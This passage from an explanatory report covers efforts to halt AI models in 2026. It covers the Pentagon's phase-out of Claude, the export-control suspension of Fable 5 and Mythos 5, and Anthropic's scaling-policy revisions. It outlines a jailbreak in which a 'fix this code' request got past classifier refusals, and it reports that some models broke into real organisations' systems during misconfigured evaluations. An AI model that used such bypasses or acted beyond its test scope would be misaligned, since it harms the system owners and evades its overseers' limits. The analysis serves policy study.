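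The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military reportedly used Claude in the campaign. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly summarised intelligence reports and looked for patterns in them, faster than an analyst could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

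Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set out the details in a memo dated 6 March. It went to senior leaders on 9 March, and CBS News obtained a copy. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them in work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

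The six months would have ended in late August and the 180 days on 2 September, but a further memo of 2 April moved the deadline to 29 September. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said that ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were looking for a replacement. But staff and contractors told Military Times in March that some users were delaying the change and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One official said that people had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand, with tools such as Excel.

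On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. He said that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

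On 5 October, in answer to a question from the BBC, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC had heard from several people that use was still widespread. Former officials and contractors said that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and several said that much of this use ran through Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline). Their accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's. He had an incentive to describe the change as smooth, while some of the BBC's sources work for contractors and may have preferred the old tool. Both sides agree that some use continued into September, more than six months after the order.

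The courts have not settled whether the order was lawful. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic against one designation, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a second one by two votes to one. The department may therefore continue to exclude Claude, according to MeriTalk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

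Policy has not changed either. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His answer leaves open other uses, which the October statement ruled out.

The Pentagon's experience is useful evidence about how long removal takes, but much weaker evidence about emergencies, because the order came out of a contract dispute and not a discovery that Claude was doing something dangerous. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth announced the designation. Officials did describe a danger, and Davies wrote of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter".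 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court accepted the government's fear that Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates. Yet the same officials kept Claude running for seven months, including during a war. Their conduct fits two explanations: they thought stopping at once would be worse than the danger, or they never thought the danger was urgent.

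Nobody stopped at once, so nobody could measure the effects of an immediate stop. The reported effects of the phase-out are frustration, slower work and the expense of replacing software, and no report links it to a failed operation or a death. People would also disagree about whether a slowdown was harmful. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with AI doing work that used to take days. Someone who thinks those strikes were necessary would count a slowdown as harm, but someone who thinks they were too hasty might count it as a benefit. The suspension of two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 was closer to a crisis halt.

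### Why removal took seven months

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The slow part is everything people have built around the model.

An organisation first has to find out where it uses the model, and much of that use may be hidden. The Pentagon's order covered its contractors, who buy software and services from others. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Anthropic's technology, because the government may ask them to certify that they have none. A contractor whose staff have never opened Claude may have a supplier two steps away that sends Claude every document they submit. In a sudden halt, the contractor would learn of its dependence when the supplier's service stopped.

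After a model is switched off, someone has to rebuild the software that relied on it. Military Times reported that Maven contained many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People write and adjust prompts by trial and error for a particular model, and another model may respond to the same prompt differently, so someone has to test each one again and usually rewrite some of them.

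The replacement also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that at the Pentagon even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Most of the work moved faster than they suggested, if Michael is right that 90% had moved by early September. But OpenAI had agreed within hours of the blacklisting to supply its models for classified networks. The move would probably have taken longer if the Pentagon had started looking for a second supplier only when the first one stopped.

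The last difficulty is that users must learn a new model's mistakes. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look. Kahn warned that when a new model arrives, they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expects a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in a switch. Nobody has reported measuring this effect at the Pentagon. If she is right, the period just after a switch is the riskiest. A hurried move to an unfamiliar model during a crisis could then do more harm than a few days without any model, because people who know they have no assistant check everything themselves.

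Despite these difficulties, a developer that runs the model on its own machines can cut off access within minutes. Replacing the model takes much longer. It took seven months to replace Claude, though it could have been done faster. People had permission to take six months, were fighting a war, and in some cases hoped the order would go away. The harm of a sudden halt builds up between losing the model and having a working replacement.

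How much this gap matters depends on the other terms of the formula. Suppose that a halt does 1 unit of harm a day until a substitute works, that the halt will outlast the search for one, and that the feared danger is the same as in the earlier example, with H at 1,000 units and e at 0.5. The break-even probability would then be:

| Days until a substitute works | Harm of the halt (S) | Break-even probability |
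|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 14 | 14 | 2.8% |
| 60 | 60 | 12% |
| 220 | 220 | 44% |

An organisation that needs 220 days to replace a model, about as long as the Pentagon took from the announcement to the confirmation, should prefer to carry on unless the danger is almost as likely as not. One that faces the same danger but can have a substitute ready in two days should accept a halt even if the danger is unlikely. The daily harm from a halt may also fall as people find workarounds, as the Italian developers did.

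### When "too embedded to stop" becomes an excuse

The table can also be used to argue for never stopping. S and the break-even probability rise whenever a customer builds a service on a model or people forget a manual procedure. If S started at 2 units and doubled every year, with H and e unchanged, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to 6.4% in four years. A developer that put the danger at 1% would halt in the first year but carry on in the third, even though the model was just as dangerous, because people had become less able to do without it. H may also grow, since a model in more places can do more damage, but it may not grow as fast as S.

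A developer earns more from customers who cannot leave, and a customer saves money by not maintaining an alternative to the model. The customer may also assume that nobody would dare to switch off a service that so many others need. Banks that expect a government rescue similarly have less reason to be careful, and in the 2008 crisis governments rescued some whose failure would have hurt too many people.

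*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Each step can look sensible on its own, and an institution that refuses to take it falls behind its competitors. On this view, growing dependence on AI makes dangerous systems harder to stop and also weakens the people who would have to decide to stop them.

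The argument is largely theoretical, and the Pentagon's experience partly contradicts it. The Pentagon removed Claude in wartime because a senior official ordered it to, even though its staff liked the model. But it replaced Claude mostly with other companies' frontier models, so it became less dependent on Anthropic without necessarily becoming less dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with dependence on AI, which changing suppliers does not reduce.

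Customers can also object to a developer's ability to switch off a model. According to National Law Review, the law the court applied in its September ruling covers a supplier's potential to deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary, even without hostile intent. A developer needs that power to suspend a dangerous model. The case concerned limits on use and possible influence over the model, not an emergency suspension, and a rehearing could change the outcome. But developers may conclude from the ruling that keeping the ability to switch off their models could lose them government contracts. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

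The better answer to dependence is to reduce the harm of a halt beforehand, by testing substitutes and limiting use. American lawmakers took this approach to banks in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which left the authorities able to close a large bank and required the largest ones to write plans for their own orderly failure. An organisation that depends on a model could likewise be required to name a substitute and show that it works, for example by running on it for a day every few months. The Pentagon could have certified a second model in 2025, when nothing was urgent. A former senior official told the BBC that, when the order came, there was concern about moving to tools from OpenAI and others. Earlier tests would have shown whether that concern was justified.

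A second supplier doesn't help if the danger is common to all frontier models, because a halt might then have to cover that supplier's models too. The backup would have to be an older model, ordinary software or people. People are the hardest to keep ready. The Polish doctors still did many examinations without the software and seem to have lost some of their skill anyway, so occasional practice may not be enough. A clinic would have to measure how well its doctors do unaided, and use the software less if their results got worse.

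If no substitute passes its test, the organisation can decide from the start not to rely on the model for that function. The Pentagon's exemption rule shows what happens when an organisation leaves this question until it has to stop using the model. Offices could apply to keep Claude if they had no viable alternative, so the strongest cases came from those that had prepared least or whose use of Claude was hardest to replace. A rule can avoid rewarding poor preparation by giving exemptions an end date and requiring the holder to develop a substitute by then.

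All this costs money, and many customers will not do it unless a contract or a law makes them. Some will therefore have no fallback when a crisis comes, and halting the model will do more harm because they did not prepare. Keeping it running for a while can then be the less harmful choice. But a developer or a government should still keep the ability to stop the model at once, because even in the worst row of the table, a halt is right if the probability of the danger is above 44%.

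## What is lost when defensive uses are halted along with dangerous ones?

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, but in June 2026, users of two newer Anthropic models lost access to them in a single evening. Some of those users had been trying to find security flaws in software before criminals did.

Most programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over a list of passwords. An attacker who finds one writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of it, while a defender writes a patch to correct it. The defender then has to check that the patch works, often by attacking the program again with something close to an exploit. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities therefore helps both attackers and defenders.

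One reason to give defenders a head start is that they have to close every way in and then get everyone who runs the program to install the patch, while an attacker needs only one way in and can use it the same day. Anthropic tried to provide that head start with Project Glasswing. In early April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not willing to release to the public, so that they could repair their software before other models with the same skill appeared. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June.

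A general halt tends to restrict honest users first. Criminals can turn to a foreign service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but a bank's security staff usually can't send its code to a foreign service without breaking the bank's rules. In the break-even formula, the defenders' loss raises S, and the attackers' alternatives lower e.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards.

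Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, tested Fable 5. It is unclear whether the government had asked them to. They used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its corrections, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that tested the patches. This account comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, who read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

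Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic kept them running.

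The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had placed the models under export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for every customer and left its other models available, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

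Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the Commerce Department was using this power for the first time. Export specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use a model remotely and the export rules don't cover remote access.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

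### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter to Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already reached Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group, or how the White House knew. Anthropic told him that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Outsiders had also reached the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

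David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the administration's case publicly, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined because he did not consider the jailbreak serious. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be anything but serious. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the government in the same way because none had surpassed Mythos.

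Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models of this kind. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks later. In between, it doubled its safeguards staff, and internal and external testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. No one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Still, an official who had read the May statement had good reason to take news of any bypass seriously.

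Anthropic and the administration disagreed mainly about what a small hole in the safeguards proves. Suppose safeguards always show small holes before they fail completely, and an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the current ones are about to fail. If 95% of sound safeguards also have small holes, finding one raises that chance only to about 1.05%. If only 20% of sound safeguards have them, it rises to nearly 5%. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has holes of this kind. If that is true, the chance stays close to 1%. The administration reacted as if such a hole were unusual.

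Officials could not have known on Friday afternoon how narrow the hole was, which is an argument for suspending Fable 5 for a day or two while someone checked. It is a much weaker argument for an 18-day suspension, or for one that included the Mythos 5 partners, whom Anthropic had already vetted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Nobody can verify that, but a developer with no plan for a short suspension may have a longer and broader one imposed on it.

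### The open letter and its critics

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published a letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter had over 40 signatories that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), about 100 by the next day (Kahn, *'Fix this code'*, 2026) and nearly 150 on 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). They included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and staff from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom.

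The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are not the only ones good at finding and exploiting flaws. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7, could do the same kind of code review. Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The order had therefore taken tools from defenders while attackers still had equivalent ones.

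Moussouris went further and argued that the behaviour Amazon had found cannot be removed without harming defence. Defenders fix faulty code and test the fix every day, and a model that refuses to do this is less useful to them. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, restricted "intrusion software" in wording so broad that it also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She spent years on the American team that renegotiated the rules and won exemptions for defensive work.

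SC Media reported two critical replies. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". If GPT-5.5 can do the same work, defenders could have switched to it and lost little, but if it can't, the government's fear is harder to dismiss. The signatories could answer that even a small loss is too much when a halt protects nobody, but that is a weaker claim than saying the order endangered the country.

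Korman also pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Some who did have access kept it, because the order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they could still use it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Fable 5, which everyone lost, had been available for three days and was designed to refuse much security work. That week, BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reported that security specialists were also telling operators of industrial machinery that they didn't need Mythos.

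heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that other Glasswing participants did lose access, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Techzine describes months of negotiation over what the agency would be allowed to do with the model, so the American order explains only part of the agency's delay.

### Checking Anthropic's claim

Anthropic claimed that other models could do what Fable 5 did. It had an obvious interest in saying so, since it was losing business every day and had confidentially filed to go public. It tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

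Moussouris is the closest thing to an independent check. She is a respected outside specialist, but Anthropic chose her, and she describes reading the paper, not repeating the experiments. She says the other signatories had not read it when they signed. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding would be valuable because the Commerce Department issued the order, but it comes through Anthropic and doesn't establish what weaker models can do.

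The claim is probably true. If it were false, anyone with the paper and a GPT-5.5 account could show that in an afternoon, and Anthropic had gone through the evidence with Amazon and the government before publishing. But the claim establishes less than it seems to. Some of the flaws were already public, so they may have been in a weaker model's training data. Matching one demonstration with weaker models also does not show what an attacker could do with Fable 5 by using the same trick for a month.

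A neutral body should have run this comparison in the first few days. Instead, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and her involvement may have helped bring on the controls. A developer that expects this reaction has less reason to show outsiders a worrying report.

### Would the lost days have produced repairs?

Neither Anthropic's account of the episode nor Moussouris's essays name a network that attackers broke into because defenders lacked the two models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but it gives no example of anyone coming to harm. The damage to defence over the 18 days is therefore a prediction, and Project Glasswing's records give some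 idea of how large it could have been.

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. People had carefully checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, and that they had patched 75. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard for the same day as showing 1,596 reported and 97 patched across all severity levels.

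Some of this gap was temporary, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some projects patch without announcing it. But Anthropic said that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work. It also said several maintainers were overwhelmed, and some of them had asked it to report more slowly.

The gap remained at the end of the summer. Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a security company whose chief executive signed the open letter. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which Anthropic had entered 2,736 in its disclosure ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, whereas the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

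If the higher figure of 421 is right, maintainers patched about 320 flaws between late May and the start of September, or roughly three a day. At that pace, the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May would have kept them busy for more than a year. An 18-day break in finding new flaws would have delayed very few of these repairs and might have given some maintainers a rest.

Companies that repair their own code can act on new findings sooner. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic's customers used another of its models, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. If the June order had covered all of Anthropic's models, and those customers had found no substitute, it would have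 delayed about 1,800 repairs over 18 days. The order did not cover Opus, which is probably the main reason the harm stayed small.

Slow repair also weakens the defenders' argument because a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any thief, and a faster search makes the list longer. But leaving the flaws undiscovered does not make them safe. Garrity found 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that different people find the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers. Moussouris notes that in July the White House opened a national clearinghouse to check findings and decide which to repair first. It may do more for defence than a few extra weeks with a stronger model.

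### When a model is far ahead of the rest

The signatories and the government both assumed that the size of Mythos's lead mattered, but outsiders disagree about how large it was. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The two claims may concern different skills, since finding a flaw is easier than combining several into a working attack.

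The lead raises the effectiveness of a halt and its harm together, because attackers and defenders alike lose something that they cannot get elsewhere. The figures below are invented to show how this works, with the feared harm (H) at 1,000 units:

| Situation | Effectiveness (e) | Harm of the halt (S) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, everyone loses access | 0.05 | 2 | 4% |
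| Large lead, everyone loses access, defenders repair quickly | 0.8 | 40 | 5% |
| Large lead, everyone loses access, defenders repair slowly | 0.8 | 8 | 1% |
| Large lead, vetted defenders keep access | 0.7 | 4 | 0.6% |

A larger lead over attackers' alternatives hardly changes the threshold for a halt if defenders are making full use of the model. A larger lead does make a halt easier to justify when defenders can't repair what they find, or when the best of them keep their access. The case for a halt with no exceptions is therefore fairly narrow. The model has to be well ahead of anything attackers can get elsewhere, somebody must have found a way to reach its most dangerous abilities, and the developer must be unable to separate trustworthy users from the rest in the time available. A danger that comes from the model itself, whoever is using it, would also justify such a halt, because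 vetting users doesn't help.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It uses similar criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It would score high on the last because it requires typing only three words, which newspapers had printed by 15 June.

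For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Until then, the default is to carry on. That is reasonable for the Amazon report but risky in a real emergency, when confirmation may take longer than the attack. The company also plans to have a team watch for reports around the clock, which would shorten the wait.

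### Keeping defenders' access

Governments and developers have tried several measures short of a full halt, including vetting the defenders. Glasswing does this for organisations, and Anthropic has a separate scheme that lets individual security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June similarly restored Mythos 5 to organisations on a list that he could change "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On the same day OpenAI, also under government pressure, released a preview of its new flagship model only to partners approved one by one, according to The Next Web (2026).

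An access list can help in a crisis only if it exists beforehand. The government took two weeks to approve the Mythos 5 partners, although Anthropic had already vetted them for Glasswing. Lists also leave people out. The American cyber defence agency, CISA, only received Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the first companies, and Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had not given the agency clear parameters for using the model. Small hospitals and water companies are frequent targets but have little chance of getting on a list. OODA Loop reported that in August 116 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a government effort to improve access to defensive tools for organisations like these. Each organisation added to a list is also another place from which access can leak, as it did in April.

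A developer can also keep the model running for everyone and block only the dangerous functions, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. This also hampers defenders, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that routine debugging is the daily work of defence and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has admitted that more harmless requests are blocked but hasn't said how many, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the change was worthwhile.

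OpenAI combined the two approaches in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. It restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In one respect this is better than Anthropic's arrangement on 12 June, because OpenAI divided access before the release and nobody had to improvise the division on a Friday evening. But a small group of testers can't repair much of the world's software. Whether the arrangement also keeps attackers out depends on the public version's filter, a safeguard that Fable 5 also had.

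### When the halt also stops the testing

On 23 July, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers, and resumed them only after several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A week into the halt, it disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The tests had themselves become dangerous, so it was sensible to stop them while engineers repaired the setup.

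Developers use evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. A halt that covers evaluations therefore cuts off much of what the developer could learn while it waits. If testing stops while customers keep using the model, the danger continues and nobody measures it. The June order had a similar flaw. It required a licence for Anthropic's foreign employees to use the models, so for two weeks it shut out some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards the government was complaining about.

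A halt rule can keep testing going by treating it separately from use. The developer would immediately stop customer access or risky evaluations but keep a copy of the model on machines without internet access, where a few named people from the company and an outside body could continue testing it. If a test setup is the problem, the rule should specify who checks the new one and by when, since every day without tests makes restarting harder to justify.

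## Does one developer's halt make the world safer if its rivals carry on?

The June order took two Anthropic models off the market and left every competitor's models running. A voluntary halt has much the same effect. It stops whatever harm the developer's own models are doing, but if the developer also stops building new ones for long, its rivals may reach the next and more dangerous generation without it. Some people in the industry conclude that a careful developer makes the world less safe by stopping. Critics reply that any company could excuse itself this way. Anthropic adopted the first argument as policy in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop.

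### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The rules were if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready or pause development and release until it did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and regulators in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

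The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But this was in a footnote, and many people believed that Anthropic had made a binding commitment. Some critics recall employees telling them so.

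Anthropic gave up the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If one pauses to put safeguards in place while others go on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, which it can do best on the most capable models. The world could then end up less safe than if that developer had carried on. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

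Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first covers what it will do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to keep states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list if its competitors don't.

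Williams and Freund describe the effect as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged behind. Under the new one, it starts lower and adds stronger safeguards if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Under both policies, Anthropic stays at its starting point unless somebody establishes the relevant facts about its rivals.

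### When Anthropic would still delay

In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. In February, it defined this as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk and that its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch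 up, but not necessarily a delay.

None of this covers a close race against a careless rival, the case the company's argument is about. That omission is deliberate, but the promise to delay also requires clear evidence of a lead, which matters in a crisis. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. If its executives can't agree whether a rival is two months behind or six, they don't have that evidence, and the promise doesn't apply.

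Anthropic may also justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

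Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, after readers asked about the wording, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic (2026) describes the addition in its update log as a clarification of something already true. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its commitments don't cover. Considering a pause and deciding against it would satisfy this sentence, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

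The July version also defines a highly capable model more narrowly. The threshold is crossed only if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. Steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic's promises to delay therefore apply only at a very advanced stage.

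### Why the promise went

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has called the move away from an implied unilateral pause its biggest change. One of his reasons, as Williams and Freund summarise them, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have obliged it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. He also doubts that governments will regulate the industry sufficiently. In his view, the if-then commitments were always meant to lead to regulation, but the political will for slowing AI down has turned out much weaker than he hoped.

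Anthropic (2026) gave a further reason in the post announcing the new version. It had expected the thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. It took precautions anyway, but others had little reason to follow when Anthropic itself was unsure of the risk.

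The point about incentives is good, but the new policy has a similar flaw. Anthropic promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, which gives it an incentive to conclude that it doesn't. Outsiders would also find it harder to check Anthropic's estimate of a rival's progress than a test of its own model.

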